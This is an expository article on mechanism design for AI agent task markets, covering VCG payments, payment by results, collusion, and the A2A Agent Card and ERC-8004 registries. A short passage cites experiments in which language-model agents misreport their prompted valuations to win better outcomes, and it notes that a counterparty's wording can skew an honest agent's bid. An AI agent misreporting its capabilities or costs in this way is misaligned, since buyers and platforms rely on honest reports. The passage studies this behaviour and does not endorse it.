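# Truthful capability reporting by AI agents: VCG payments and the limits set by collusion

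## Capability markets, private information and truthful reports

A capability market is a market in which AI agents offer to perform tasks, and a platform uses their reports to decide which agent gets each task and how much to pay for it. An agent is an AI system that submits reports and does the work. Its operator is the person or firm that owns it, instructs it and keeps its profit. The platform's decisions depend on facts that only the agents and their operators know. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information, addresses this problem by setting payments so that honest reports are the most profitable. The best-known payments of this kind, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves (VCG), give each participant the difference its presence makes to total reported welfare. Under VCG payments, no participant can gain by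 lying alone, but participants who agree on their lies beforehand can still profit.

### One task, three offers

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants her checkout code moved to a new payments library. A working result is worth $1,000 to her, and a broken one is worth nothing. Three operators have agents, named Alder, Birch and Cedar, that could do the job. The figures below are the true ones, and each operator knows only its own.

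| Agent | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $200 | 90% | $700 |
| Birch | $120 | 60% | $480 |
| Cedar | $300 | 95% | $650 |

Alder should get the job, but the platform sees only claims. Suppose it gives the task to the agent with the largest claimed value minus claimed cost, and pays that agent its claimed cost whether or not the code works. An honest operator then earns nothing. Alder's operator can claim a cost of $249, still beat Cedar by a dollar, and keep $49. Birch's operator can earn more by exaggerating both skill and cost. If it claims a 90% chance of success and a cost of $190, Birch's claimed value minus cost is $710, which beats an honest Alder and earns the operator $70. The shop owner then expects $410 from the deal instead of $700. Of the $290 she loses, $70 goes to Birch's operator and $220 is lost because the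 wrong agent did the work.

Cedar's operator can't profit from lying if the other two are honest. But once Alder's operator marks its cost up to $249, Cedar's operator can win the job by claiming "certain" success at $340, and make a $40 profit. The best lie therefore depends on a guess about the others' lies, as well as on the payment rule. If the platform paid a flat $250 to whichever agent claimed the lowest cost, Alder's operator would have reason to understate its cost, say at $100, to undercut Birch.

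### What the platform can see afterwards

A platform could try to punish false claims once the work is done, but how effective this is depends on what the claim was about.

Cost is the hardest to check. An operator pays for computing time, outside tools and perhaps a human reviewer, and gives up whatever else the agent could have been doing. The delivered code shows none of this. A platform that bills by resource use can at least meter that use. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decentralized agent markets, makes this a separate requirement called "metering integrity", which bounds the gap between recorded and actual use. But a meter does not show the price the operator pays for its computing, or the value of the work it turned down.

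Capacity is how many tasks an agent can handle at once or by a given time. The platform notices when an operator overstates capacity, because the agent misses deadlines. But if the operator understates it, perhaps to keep prices up, the platform can't tell the idle agent from a busy one.

Quality is how good the delivered work is, and the platform can observe it about as well as it can test the work. Sun and colleagues separate objective tasks, for which the parties can agree on a checkable acceptance condition, from subjective tasks, which someone has to judge. Moving a checkout to a new library is mostly objective because tests either pass or fail, although code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain.

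The chance of success differs from all of these because the platform never observes it. The platform sees only whether the agent succeeded or failed at the task. If Birch fails, its operator can point out that an agent with a 90% chance also fails one time in ten. Repeated tasks provide better evidence. Over ten similar tasks, an agent with a true 90% chance succeeds six times or fewer only about 1.3% of the time, so a record of six out of ten casts doubt on the claim. But this test requires ten comparable tasks and an agent that stays the same throughout, and an operator can swap the underlying model between tasks. The operator may also not know the agent's chance of success very well if it has tested the agent only a few times on this kind of work.

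### The vocabulary of truthful reporting

In mechanism design, a mechanism is a rule that turns reports into an assignment of tasks and a set of payments. One poor mechanism gives the task to the agent with the largest claimed surplus and pays that agent its claimed cost. A participant's type is its private information, which for Birch is the pair $120 and 60%. A capability report is what an agent tells the platform about its type, and Birch reported $190 and 90%. Utility is a participant's net gain in money, which is value minus payment for a buyer and payment minus cost for a seller. Birch's operator got a utility of $70 by lying.

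A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if no participant acting alone can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The simplest example is a posted price, a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on anyone's report. If the platform offers Alder the job at $250 and asks only whether its cost is below that, Alder's operator does best by answering honestly, no matter what Birch and Cedar claim.

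Ex-post truthfulness is a weaker standard, under which no participant acting alone can gain by misreporting, whatever the others' types, provided the others report honestly. That condition matters when one agent's earnings depend on another agent's work. Suppose a testing agent is paid only if the whole build works. It does best to report its own reliability honestly if the coding agent has done the same, but if the coding agent's operator has exaggerated, the tester may do better with a false report that keeps it out of a job likely to fail. A still weaker standard requires only that honest reporting be each participant's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others. Sun and colleagues accordingly define incentive compatibility as truthful reporting being optimal "under the declared solution concept". A market operator who claims incentive compatibility without naming the concept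 does not tell participants which of these standards the market meets.

The revelation principle shows that requiring honest reports restricts the designer only lightly, because whatever a mechanism achieves when every participant reports in its own best interest, another mechanism can achieve with honest reports. The proof constructs this second mechanism. Each participant reports its type, and the mechanism works out the report that the participant would have sent under the old rules and applies those rules to it. If Alder's operator would have added $49 to its cost, the new mechanism adds the $49 itself, so the operator gains nothing by adding it again.

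Besides truthful reports, a capability market needs agents willing to join and a platform that can cover its payments. Individual rationality means that an honest participant does not lose by taking part. This calculation has to include the chance of not getting paid. A fee of $210, due only on success, is more than Alder's cost of $200, but at a 90% chance of success it brings in $189 on average, so Alder's operator should not take part. Budget balance means that the platform pays out no more than it takes in. A platform that charges the shop owner $230 and pays Alder's operator $250 loses $20 and so fails this condition. Sun and colleagues require budget balance only in expectation.

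Both definitions of truthfulness include the words "acting alone", so they don't cover two operators who agree on their reports before the platform asks for them. Sun and colleagues list collusion resistance as a separate property, defined as a bound on the extra utility a coalition can gain by coordinating its deviations. A mechanism can have perfect dominant-strategy truthfulness without having such a bound.

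### Two places where a lie can enter

In the classical theory, a single party has a type, meaning its private information, and makes one report. With an AI agent, the information can be misreported at two points: when the operator tells the agent what its costs and abilities are, and when the agent reports them to the platform.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) use this structure for their experiments in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* Each agent is a language model that learns its private valuation from its system prompt, the instructions its operator writes before any exchange begins. If Birch were such an agent and its operator wrote "your cost is $190" in the prompt, Birch could report that figure accurately and the platform would still receive the operator's lie. Even if the operator wrote the true cost, $120, Birch might report something else because it miscalculated, or because it bargained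 out of habit in a market where bargaining gains nothing.

These two failures call for different remedies. A truthful mechanism removes the operator's reason to put $190 in the prompt, because the operator keeps the profit and so responds to payments. It does not ensure that the model will then report $120. An experiment on models has the opposite limitation. Albayaydh and Zhao record a violation when the valuation an agent discloses differs from the one in its prompt in a way that turns the outcome in the agent's favour. This is a sensible measure of the agent's conduct, but it treats the prompt as the truth, so it cannot detect a lie by the operator.

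Outsiders can also influence the second step. Sun and colleagues treat it as a separate threat when a counterparty's wording changes an honest agent's bid while the facts of the task stay the same. The report is then wrong even though neither the operator nor the agent set out to deceive anyone.

### How agents advertise today: A2A

The Agent Card, part of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, is the most widely backed format for describing an agent to strangers. Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August, and more than 150 organizations support the protocol. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable release fit for production.

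An Agent Card is a small structured text file that an operator publishes at a fixed path on its own domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires it to contain a name, a description, a version number, the addresses at which the agent takes requests, the input and output formats it handles, a list called "capabilities" and a list of skills. The "capabilities" list covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream partial results, which a client can find out by trying. Capability in the economist's sense is listed under skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may include sample requests.

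The standard card has no field for a price, a cost, free capacity or a success rate. An operator could add these figures through the protocol's extension mechanism, but they would be self-reported. The specification describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at" but gives no probability. Its sample card, for a fictional route planner, lists a skill that "calculates the optimal driving route". Nothing on the card would help a client check that claim, and the protocol deliberately hides the agent's tools, memory and internal state.

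Much therefore depends on the text of the skill list. According to Ghumare, routing agents, which pass tasks to other agents, read the skills when deciding where to send a job, so the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation. The protocol has no standard registry of cards and no agreed meaning for skill names, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide, and matching a task to an agent depends on a language model's judgement or the client's own routing table. The trimmed card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documentation keeps five fields, including the skill list.

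Version 1.0 did tighten the signature. To sign its card, an operator puts the text into a standard form, computes a signature over it with a private key, and attaches the result. A client fetches the matching public key, puts the card it received into the same standard form, and uses the key to check the signature against it. This defeats an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send work. Signing remains optional, and the specification recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card. Ghumare notes that a valid signature shows the card is intact, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. The signature doesn't show how skilled the agent is, so if Birch's operator writes "succeeds nine times in ten" on a card and signs it, the signature verifies whether or not the claim is true.

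### On-chain registries

A second approach puts the directory on a public blockchain. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft Ethereum standard that extends A2A with three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Sun and colleagues still list it as a draft. According to the proposal, the extension is needed because A2A lets agents advertise their skills but does not inherently cover how strangers find and trust one another.

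The identity registry gives each agent a permanent entry that points to its description. CryptoSlate reports that the proposal itself warns that advertised capabilities "might be non-functional or malicious", so an entry proves only whose description it is. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that registration in general can confirm who a provider is, but not necessarily whether the provider can do the task.

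The other two registries are meant to fill that gap. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, which could in time add up to the ten-task record that would expose Birch. So far the records look thin. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, an undated post on an Ethereum research forum, reports about 200,000 registered agents on more than 23 blockchains and about 194,000 pieces of feedback, or roughly one per agent. The figures are rounded and come from someone promoting a competing design, but they would have to be off by a factor of ten for the average agent to have a usable history. The same author runs one agent under three entries with separate scores, and nothing on any chain links them. An operator could do this deliberately to escape a bad record or to submit false-name reports, which are reports under an extra identity it controls.

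The validation registry is for checks on the work itself. Other parties can repeat the computation with a deposit at stake, or the agent can supply a cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware that a particular program produced the output. Each check covers one delivered result. Sun and colleagues distinguish such checks from what they call capability soundness, which ties advertised performance on a reference set of tasks to the agent actually in service. The closest thing they find is attested evaluation, in which secure hardware certifies that the model with the benchmark score is the model now answering requests. For full soundness, they would also want the claimed success rate, the agent's complete configuration and the period for which the claim holds to match the live service. Even then, the certificate would cover only skill. The platform would still depend on the operator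 to report cost and spare capacity, and on payments that give the operator a reason to report them honestly.

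## How VCG payments make truth-telling a dominant strategy

Under VCG, an agent's reported cost helps decide whether it gets a task, but its payment for doing the task depends only on what the other participants report. The agent's operator therefore has no reason to inflate the reported cost.

### The rule and an example

The platform collects a report from every participant and selects the assignment of tasks with the highest total reported welfare, meaning reported values minus reported costs. It then pays each participant the difference its presence makes to the others, which is their total reported welfare under the selected assignment minus the highest total they could have reached without it. When the difference is negative, the participant pays that amount to the platform.

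In symbols, let vᵢ(x) be the true value of an assignment x to participant i, which is negative if the assignment leaves i with a cost. Let wᵢ(x) be the value that i reports, and let W₋ᵢ(x) be the sum of everyone else's reported values. The platform selects the assignment s that maximizes wᵢ(x) + W₋ᵢ(x). Without i, it would have selected s₋ᵢ, the assignment that is best for the others alone. The VCG payment to i is

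tᵢ = W₋ᵢ(s) − W₋ᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

Suppose a task is worth 100 to an honest buyer, and agents A, B and C can do it at costs of 30, 45 and 60. All three are certain to succeed, so cost is the only private information. Total welfare is 70 if A does the task, 55 if B does and 40 if C does, so the platform selects A. The welfare of everyone except A is then 100, all of it the buyer's, because B and C do nothing. Without A, the platform would have selected B, and the others' welfare would have been 100 − 45 = 55. The platform therefore pays A 100 − 55 = 45, and A's operator earns 15 after costs. B and C get nothing, because the others reach the same total with or without them. The buyer pays the 45 and gains 55.

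For a single task, then, the winner gets the lowest losing report. The table shows what A or B can achieve by lying alone.

| Agent and report | Outcome | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A reports 30 (honest) | A wins and receives 45 | 15 |
| A reports any other cost below 45 | A wins and receives 45 | 15 |
| A reports more than 45 | B wins | 0 |
| B reports 45 (honest) | A wins | 0 |
| B reports any other cost above 30 | A wins | 0 |
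| B reports less than 30 | B wins, receives 30 and bears a cost of 45 | −15 |

At an exact tie, the agent gets either the winning or the losing result, so ties don't add a third possibility. A's operator can't raise its profit above 15, and B's operator can't raise its profit above zero. B's operator can increase the payment to A by reporting 55, for example, but it gets none of the increase.

Honesty is still A's best choice when the others lie. Suppose B's operator understates B's cost as 25. If A reports honestly, it loses the task and earns nothing. A could win the task by reporting 20, but the platform would then pay A 25 for work that costs 30.

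The same rule handles capacity, which operators may be tempted to understate. Suppose the buyer has two such tasks, each worth 100, and A can do both at a cost of 30 each, while B and C can do only one each. If A's operator reports A's capacity honestly, A does both tasks. Without A, B and C would do them at a total cost of 105, so the platform pays A 105 and the operator earns 45. If the operator hides half of A's capacity, B takes the other task, A receives 60 for the one it does, and the operator earns only 30. Because hiding capacity lowers the operator's profit, the platform doesn't need to check whether A was really busy.

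### The proof

The general argument takes five steps.

1. Take any participant i and hold everyone else's reports fixed, whether or not they are honest.
2. Participant i's utility is its true value for the selected assignment plus its payment, or vᵢ(s) + W₋ᵢ(s) − W₋ᵢ(s₋ᵢ).
3. The platform computes the last term, W₋ᵢ(s₋ᵢ), without using i's report, so i can't change it.
4. Participant i therefore wants vᵢ(s) + W₋ᵢ(s) to be as large as possible. Its report affects this sum only by changing which assignment the platform selects.
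5. The platform selects the assignment that maximizes wᵢ(x) + W₋ᵢ(x). If i is honest, wᵢ equals vᵢ, and the platform maximizes exactly the sum that i wants to be large. No false report can produce a larger one.

Holmström (1979) gives a compact version of this argument in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, explaining that the payments make the individual's objective the same as the group's. The payment adds the reported welfare of the buyer and rival operators to an operator's own, even if the operator cares nothing for them.

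An honest participant's utility equals the highest total welfare with it minus the highest total without it. For A, this is 70 − 55 = 15. The difference can't be negative if the platform can leave the participant out at no cost to anyone. Under that condition the mechanism is individually rational, meaning that honest participants don't lose by joining.

### From Vickrey to Groves

Vickrey developed the idea in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) to address market power. He imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from all its sellers and sells it to all its buyers. The agency needs true supply and demand curves to find the efficient quantity, but traders who are few enough to affect the price have reason to understate them. Vickrey proposed paying a seller for each unit the price that would have resulted had the seller stopped at that unit. A seller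 who holds back supply then loses more in payment than it saves in cost.

For a single item, Vickrey proposed sealed bids, with the item going to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. When bidders compete for a contract, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, which is why A receives 45. Vickrey valued the rule for saving bidders effort as well as for encouraging honesty. A bidder only has to work out what the contract is worth to itself, without estimating what its rivals will do, as it must under ordinary sealed bidding.

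Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, applied the same idea to goods that a group shares, such as street lighting. People have a reason to understate how much they want such a good if their share of the bill rises with their stated demand. In Clarke's scheme, an authority assigns each person a share of the unit price before anyone reports. Each person pays a fixed charge equal to that share times the quantity the group would have chosen without their report. If the report raises the quantity, the person also pays the cost of the extra units, less what the others say those units are worth to them. If the report lowers the quantity, the person gets a corresponding refund. Since people cannot change their own fixed charge, they only need to consider the variable part when deciding what to report, and that part reflects the report's effect on everyone else. Clarke showed that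 the contributions always at least cover the cost of the good.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) asked how the head of a conglomerate could get accurate information from the managers of its semi-autonomous units, and found compensation rules that lead them to act as a team. Of the three problems, this is perhaps the closest to that of a platform coordinating agents that know more than it does. According to Holmström, Groves's original model allowed only partial communication, and Groves and Loeb proved in 1975 that the scheme makes honesty a dominant strategy when participants can communicate fully. Clarke had already proved this for cases in which a single number describes each person's preferences.

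The general form, called a Groves payment, is

tᵢ = W₋ᵢ(s) + hᵢ,

where hᵢ is any amount that does not depend on i's report. The VCG payment sets hᵢ to −W₋ᵢ(s₋ᵢ). Other choices would make participants richer or poorer without affecting their incentives, because the proof needs only that i can't influence hᵢ.

### Why other payments fail

In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Laffont and Green (1977) proved that the mechanisms that make truth-telling a dominant strategy and produce efficient outcomes are exactly those in Groves's class. This largely rules out cheaper payments that are just as truthful. Holmström notes that their proof relies on a very large set of possible preferences, which leaves open whether a platform that knows more about its participants could do better.

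He found that, for most purposes, it could not. Groves payments remain the only ones that work whenever the set of possible types is "smoothly connected", meaning that a smooth path within the set connects any two types. Every convex set, which contains all the averages of its members, is smoothly connected. For example, an agent whose cost could be any number between 20 and 80 has a convex set of types.

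The example shows why the platform has so little choice about the payment. With B at 45, efficiency requires that A win whenever its cost is below 45. Suppose the platform pays a winning A only 40. If A's true cost is 42, its operator would lose 2 by winning, so it overstates the cost and B does the work at a cost of 45. If the platform instead pays 50 and A's true cost is 47, the operator understates it and takes the task from the cheaper B. Only a payment of exactly 45 gives the operator the right incentive whatever A's true cost is. The platform can still add or subtract the same amount whether A wins or loses, which is the freedom hᵢ allows.

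Holmström's proof generalizes this reasoning. Any truthful payment equals W₋ᵢ(s) plus some remainder. An honest report maximizes the sum i cares about, so a tiny misreport barely lowers it. If the remainder rose even slightly with the misreport, i would gain by misreporting. The remainder must therefore stay constant along any smooth path between types.

Holmström's result fails when there are gaps between the possible types. If everyone knows that A's cost is either 30 or 60, the platform can pay a winning A just 31 when B reports 45. A's operator gains by winning honestly if its cost is 30, and would lose 29 by lying to win if its cost is 60. The platform pays 14 less than under VCG. But few operators' costs have such gaps, since computing prices and job lengths can vary by small amounts. Holmström considered the result negative because Groves payments need not sum to zero, and restricting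 the types usually does not help.

### When the buyer is strategic too

In the example, the platform's books balanced because the buyer reported honestly and covered A's payment. If the buyer can lie too, and the platform has to give her VCG payments, the books no longer balance.

In the simplest case, one buyer values the task at 100 and one seller can do it at a cost of 30. The seller would bear no cost if the buyer were absent, so the platform charges the buyer 30. It pays the seller 100, the value that the seller's presence gives the buyer. The buyer and the seller each receive the full gain from the trade, which is 70, and the platform runs a deficit of 70.

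Competition between sellers reduces the deficit. With A, B and C all in the market, the strategic buyer still pays 30, but A receives only 45, and the platform loses 15. Vickrey called the deficit the basic drawback of his scheme. He doubted that the benefits justified carrying it out in full, given the cost of raising public money.

The platform could try to recover the 70 by charging each side a flat fee of 35 to take part. Honest reporting would remain optimal because the fee doesn't depend on the reports. But if the task were worth only 50 to the buyer, she would pay 65 in total, and the seller would receive 15 after the fee for work that costs 30. Both would lose by taking part, so traders who expect small gains will stay away.

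Perhaps a weaker standard of honesty would help. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that a mechanism can be efficient and balance its budget if honesty only has to be optimal on average. Some participants may then expect to lose by joining, however. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this difficulty is general for one buyer and one seller trading a single indivisible item. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

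- Each trader knows its own valuation, and knows only the probability distribution of the other's.
- The two valuations are independent, and each has a positive probability density over an interval.
- The insides of the two intervals overlap, so that before the traders learn their valuations, trade might or might not be worthwhile.
- Both traders are risk-neutral, and money adds to their utility separately from the item.

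Under these conditions, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can at once make honesty optimal even on average, give every type of trader a nonnegative expected gain, and produce trade exactly when the buyer's valuation is higher than the seller's. In a task market, the seller's valuation is its cost of doing the task.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the seller's and buyer's ranges of valuations overlap. If the seller's cost always lies between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 80 and 120, the platform can post a price of 60, and every pair trades. The densities also matter. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem applies again once every valuation in the two overlapping intervals has even a small positive density.

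Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. By their formula, an efficient mechanism then needs an average subsidy of at least 16.7 per pair, which equals the whole expected gain from trade. The average VCG deficit is also 16.7, so no efficient mechanism needs a smaller subsidy than VCG in this case. Without a subsidy, the best available mechanism produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, so a task worth 60 that costs 40 goes undone. This mechanism captures about 84% of the possible gains.

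A posted price gives up more of the gains from trade but keeps dominant-strategy truthfulness and never runs a deficit. At a price of 50, the same traders realize 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, the loss from private information is at most half of the possible gains. A posted price may be good enough for a platform that can't fund a subsidy, especially one that knows little about the traders beyond their typical costs and values.

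### Six assumptions behind the proof

The proof of truthfulness is short partly because it assumes a lot about the market. An agent market can violate any of the following assumptions.

The truth-telling result assumes *private values*, meaning that each participant's value for an assignment depends only on its own information. This assumption fails if, for example, B's operator has inspected the buyer's code and found it full of undocumented patches, while A's operator has not. A's cost then depends on something that only B's operator knows, so A's operator can't report that cost accurately even if it wants to. A similar dependence arises when an agent's pay depends on whether other agents succeed, which is why payments for uncertain success need a different analysis.

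The proof adds payments directly to values, so it assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that one more unit of money is always worth the same to a participant. A tight budget breaks this assumption. If a buyer values a task at 100 but has only 40 to spend, she could report honestly and be charged 45, which she can't pay.

The proof requires exact optimization. Its last step compares the honest outcome with every alternative, so the platform has to find the best assignment. This is easy with one task and three agents. With many tasks that agents can combine in different ways, the platform may have to settle for an approximate answer, and a participant may then be able to use a false report to steer the search toward a result that is better for itself.

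The operators must trust the platform to compute payments from real reports. In the example, a platform acting for the buyer could invent a fourth agent with a cost of 31 and cut A's payment from 45 to 31. Vickrey worried about the equivalent trick in a sale, where the seller plants a bid just below the top one. He suggested having a trustworthy third party hold all the bids and having the seller show the winner the second-best bid.

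The platform also has to avoid using honest reports against the operators later. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) describes advertising markets in which sellers use past bids to set future terms. Repeat bidders can then profit from shading their bids, even if each auction is truthful on its own. If a platform learned that A's cost is 30 and offered it 31 for the next task, A's operator would earn 1 instead of 15 and have good reason to regret the honest report.

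*Enforceable payments and commitments.* The platform has to pay what it owes, and a winning agent has to do the work. B's operator avoids reporting less than 30 because it would lose 15 if it won. If it could abandon the task at no cost after winning, it would avoid this loss, and a careless or malicious underbid would go unpenalized. The buyer would then have to start again without A's work.

The proof changes one participant's report and holds the others fixed, so it doesn't cover participants who change their reports together. Vickrey and Clarke both knew of this gap. Vickrey said that his second-price argument required that bidders not collude. He also noticed that traders who can predict the price share an interest in shading the parts of their reports outside the expected range, since this improves the terms for the others at no cost to the trader.

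Clarke thought side arrangements among people sharing a public good would rarely be worth the trouble. He calculated that they could recover an excess of at most 0.05% of the cost if there were more than ten participants and the assigned prices differed by an average of 10% from the prices derived from the others' reports. That estimate relies on a fairly large group and small gaps. In a market with three agents, B's report alone moves A's payment one for one, and B's operator has no reason to raise it unless A's operator offers something in return.

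## Paying for capability when success is uncertain

In the VCG examples above, every agent was certain to succeed, so the buyer's value depended only on whether someone did the task. If agents can fail, her value also depends on how reliable the chosen agent is. Only that agent's operator knows this, so the platform has to rely on the operator's report to work out how much the agent benefits the buyer. The operator's payment then depends on the operator's own report, and VCG is no longer truthful.

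Suppose a task is worth 100 to the buyer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Agent A has a 90% chance of success and a cost of 30, and agent B has a 70% chance and a cost of 20. An agent's score is its chance of success times the value of the task, minus its cost. A scores 60 and B scores 50, so A should do the work.

With honest reports, the VCG payment to A is 40, which is the buyer's expected value of 90 minus the 50 that B would have provided. A's operator earns 10 after costs. If the operator claims that A is certain to succeed, the payment rises to 50 and the profit doubles. B's operator can use the same lie to take the task from an honest A, raising B's score to 80 and receiving 100 − 60 = 40 for work that costs 20. If both operators claim certainty, B wins because it is cheaper, even though it fails three times in ten.

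*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) gives a similar example, in which a film company offers a rendering job worth 300 to it. The cheapest of three contractors has only a 50% chance of finishing the job, but it wins by claiming it is certain to finish, and collects 180 for work that costs it 100.

Withholding the fee after a failure isn't enough to make operators report their agents' abilities truthfully. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) considers a platform that picks the agent with the highest claimed chance of success and pays a fixed amount if it succeeds. If an attempt costs nothing, every operator claims its agent is certain to succeed, because it loses nothing when the agent fails.

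### Paying for results

Porter and colleagues propose keeping the VCG formula but replacing the value the operator promises with the value the agent delivers. For a single task worth V, this works as follows.

1. Each operator reports its agent's chance of success p and cost c.
2. The platform scores each agent at pV − c and gives the task to the highest scorer. If no score is positive, nobody gets the task.
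3. The platform notes the second-best score, S, which is zero if no other agent has a positive score.
4. After the attempt, the winner receives V − S if it succeeded and pays S if it failed. The other agents receive nothing.

The winner's expected profit is therefore pV − S − c, where p and c are the true figures. This is the agent's true score minus S, so the operator's report affects whether the agent wins but not the profit from winning. The operator wants to win when its agent's true score is above S and to lose when it is below. An honest report achieves this whatever the others have reported, so the mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful.

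In the example, A receives 50 on success and pays 50 on failure. On average it receives 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40, which leaves an expected profit of 10. The table compares this rule with a VCG payment based on the reported chance of success. In each row, the other operator is honest.

| Report | Winner | Expected profit if paid on the report | Expected profit if paid on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
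| A is honest | A | 10 | 10 |
| A claims certain success | A | 20 | 10 |
| B is honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| B claims certain success | B | 20 | −10 |

A's operator in effect pays 50 for the job and receives 100 if the work succeeds. The buyer keeps 50 of the value after a success and collects 50 after a failure, so she gains 50 either way and the operator bears all the risk. Porter and colleagues prove that the buyer never loses under this rule, even if the operators lie.

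The same rule would have protected the shop owner who wanted her checkout code moved. Birch's operator won that job, worth $1,000, by claiming a 90% chance of success and a cost of $190. Under payment by results, the operator would receive $300 on success and pay $700 on failure. With Birch's true 60% chance of success and $120 cost, the operator would lose $220 on average, the same amount that was wasted by giving the job to the wrong agent.

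The rule assumes that everyone can see whether the work succeeded, that operators care only about average profit, and that the buyer states V honestly. If she too needs a VCG payment to be honest, the deficit described earlier returns.

### Several tasks

If a buyer has several tasks and their values add up, the platform can apply the rule to each task separately and keep all of its properties. The rule can lose some of these properties when tasks are worth more together than separately, even if no agent ever fails.

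Suppose a pair of completed tasks is worth 3 and either task alone is worth nothing. Each task can be done by only one agent, a different one for each task, and neither agent has any cost. VCG pays each agent the 3 that its presence adds, so the buyer pays 6 for work worth 3. Using another truthful payment rule would not prevent a loss. If one agent had a cost of 2, the pair would still be worth completing, and that agent would need at least 2 to take part. An agent with no cost could claim a cost of 2, so the platform has to pay it at least 2 to keep it honest. The same is true of the other agent, so the buyer pays at least 4. Porter and colleagues use this argument to prove that no mechanism for such tasks can be dominant-strategy truthful, efficient and individually rational while also protecting the buyer from a loss.

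If the buyer or someone else covers the loss, the other three properties still hold, unless one task also has to succeed before another can start. When tasks are independent, the platform can base an agent's payment on that agent's own results and on what the other operators claim about their agents. Once the reports are in, the payment is the same whether or not those claims are true. But if a testing agent can't start until a coding agent has succeeded, the testing agent's costs and results depend on how reliable the coding agent really is.

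Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery worth 20, in which each leg of a route costs 1 to attempt. A direct route has a single leg that succeeds 10% of the time. The alternative has two legs, each with a 50% chance of success. One operator owns the direct route and the first leg of the alternative, and another owns the second leg. The two-leg route has the higher expected welfare, so the platform chooses it. The second operator receives 18 if the delivery arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't, for an average profit of 2.5.

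Now suppose the first leg always fails, although its owner claimed 50%. The second operator never gets to attempt its leg and pays 2 every time. If it falsely claimed that its own leg was useless, the platform would use the direct route and the operator's average loss would fall to zero. Honesty is still its best choice if the first operator is honest, so the mechanism is ex-post truthful, but no longer dominant-strategy truthful. Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks depend on one another and their values don't simply add up, no efficient and individually rational mechanism can be dominant-strategy truthful, even if the buyer is willing to take a loss.

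### Asking operators about each other's agents

Sometimes an operator misjudges its own agent. In another example from Ramchurn and colleagues, a contractor sincerely believes its images are good enough for a feature film, but the film company disagrees. Other firms that have worked with the contractor may judge its work more accurately. The platform can therefore ask every participant about every agent's reliability and combine the answers, for instance in a weighted average.

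This gives operators a reason to underrate their rivals. Suppose a task is worth 100 and two agents can attempt it at no cost. Each agent's rating is the average of the success probabilities that the two operators report for it. Agent 1 is rated 70%. Agent 2's own operator reports 60% for it and agent 1's operator honestly reports 100%, so agent 2 is rated 80% and should get the task. But if agent 1's operator reports 0% instead, agent 2's rating falls to 30% and agent 1 gets the task.

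The results-based payment does not prevent this lie if the platform ignores agent 1's reports when calculating the second-best score. Agent 2 then counts as a 60% agent, and agent 1's operator earns 70 − 60 = 10 on average, when it would have earned nothing by being honest.

Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by giving the losing operators a stake in the result too. Each loser receives the value of the completed work minus the winner's reported cost and a charge that the loser's own reports can't affect. If the work fails, the loser pays that cost and the charge. An operator that steers the platform away from the best agent therefore lowers its own expected income.

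These payments can be expensive. With ratings between 60% and 80% and a charge of 60, each of the two operators receives 40 after a success and pays 60 after a failure. The platform expects to pay out at most 40 in total. If ratings could be as low as 30%, it would have to cut the charge to 30 so that the weakest agents would still join. Its expected payout could then reach 100 for work with an expected value of 80. The platform can reduce its payout by adjusting each operator's charge based on the others' reports, or by letting the weakest agents leave.

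Ramchurn and colleagues describe their mechanism as dominant-strategy truthful, but only if each operator treats the others' reliability reports as true. Without that assumption, they claim only ex-post truthfulness, which is the correct term under the definitions used here. For example, if agent 2's operator has exaggerated its agent's reliability, agent 1's operator may want to understate agent 2's reliability to make the average accurate. The platform's search is also harder, because the value of a task now depends on who performs it. Their program needed up to a minute for 50 agents and six tasks, and hours for larger cases.

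### When success is hard to observe

Sometimes only the buyer can tell how valuable the finished work is. In 2004, the economist Claudio Mezzetti proposed having participants report twice. As Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues explain in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024), participants first report their private information, which the mechanism uses to choose an assignment. Once they know the result, they report how much they gained or lost, and the mechanism uses these second reports to set the payments. An agent's pay can then reflect what its work was worth to the buyer, even if the platform can't judge the work.

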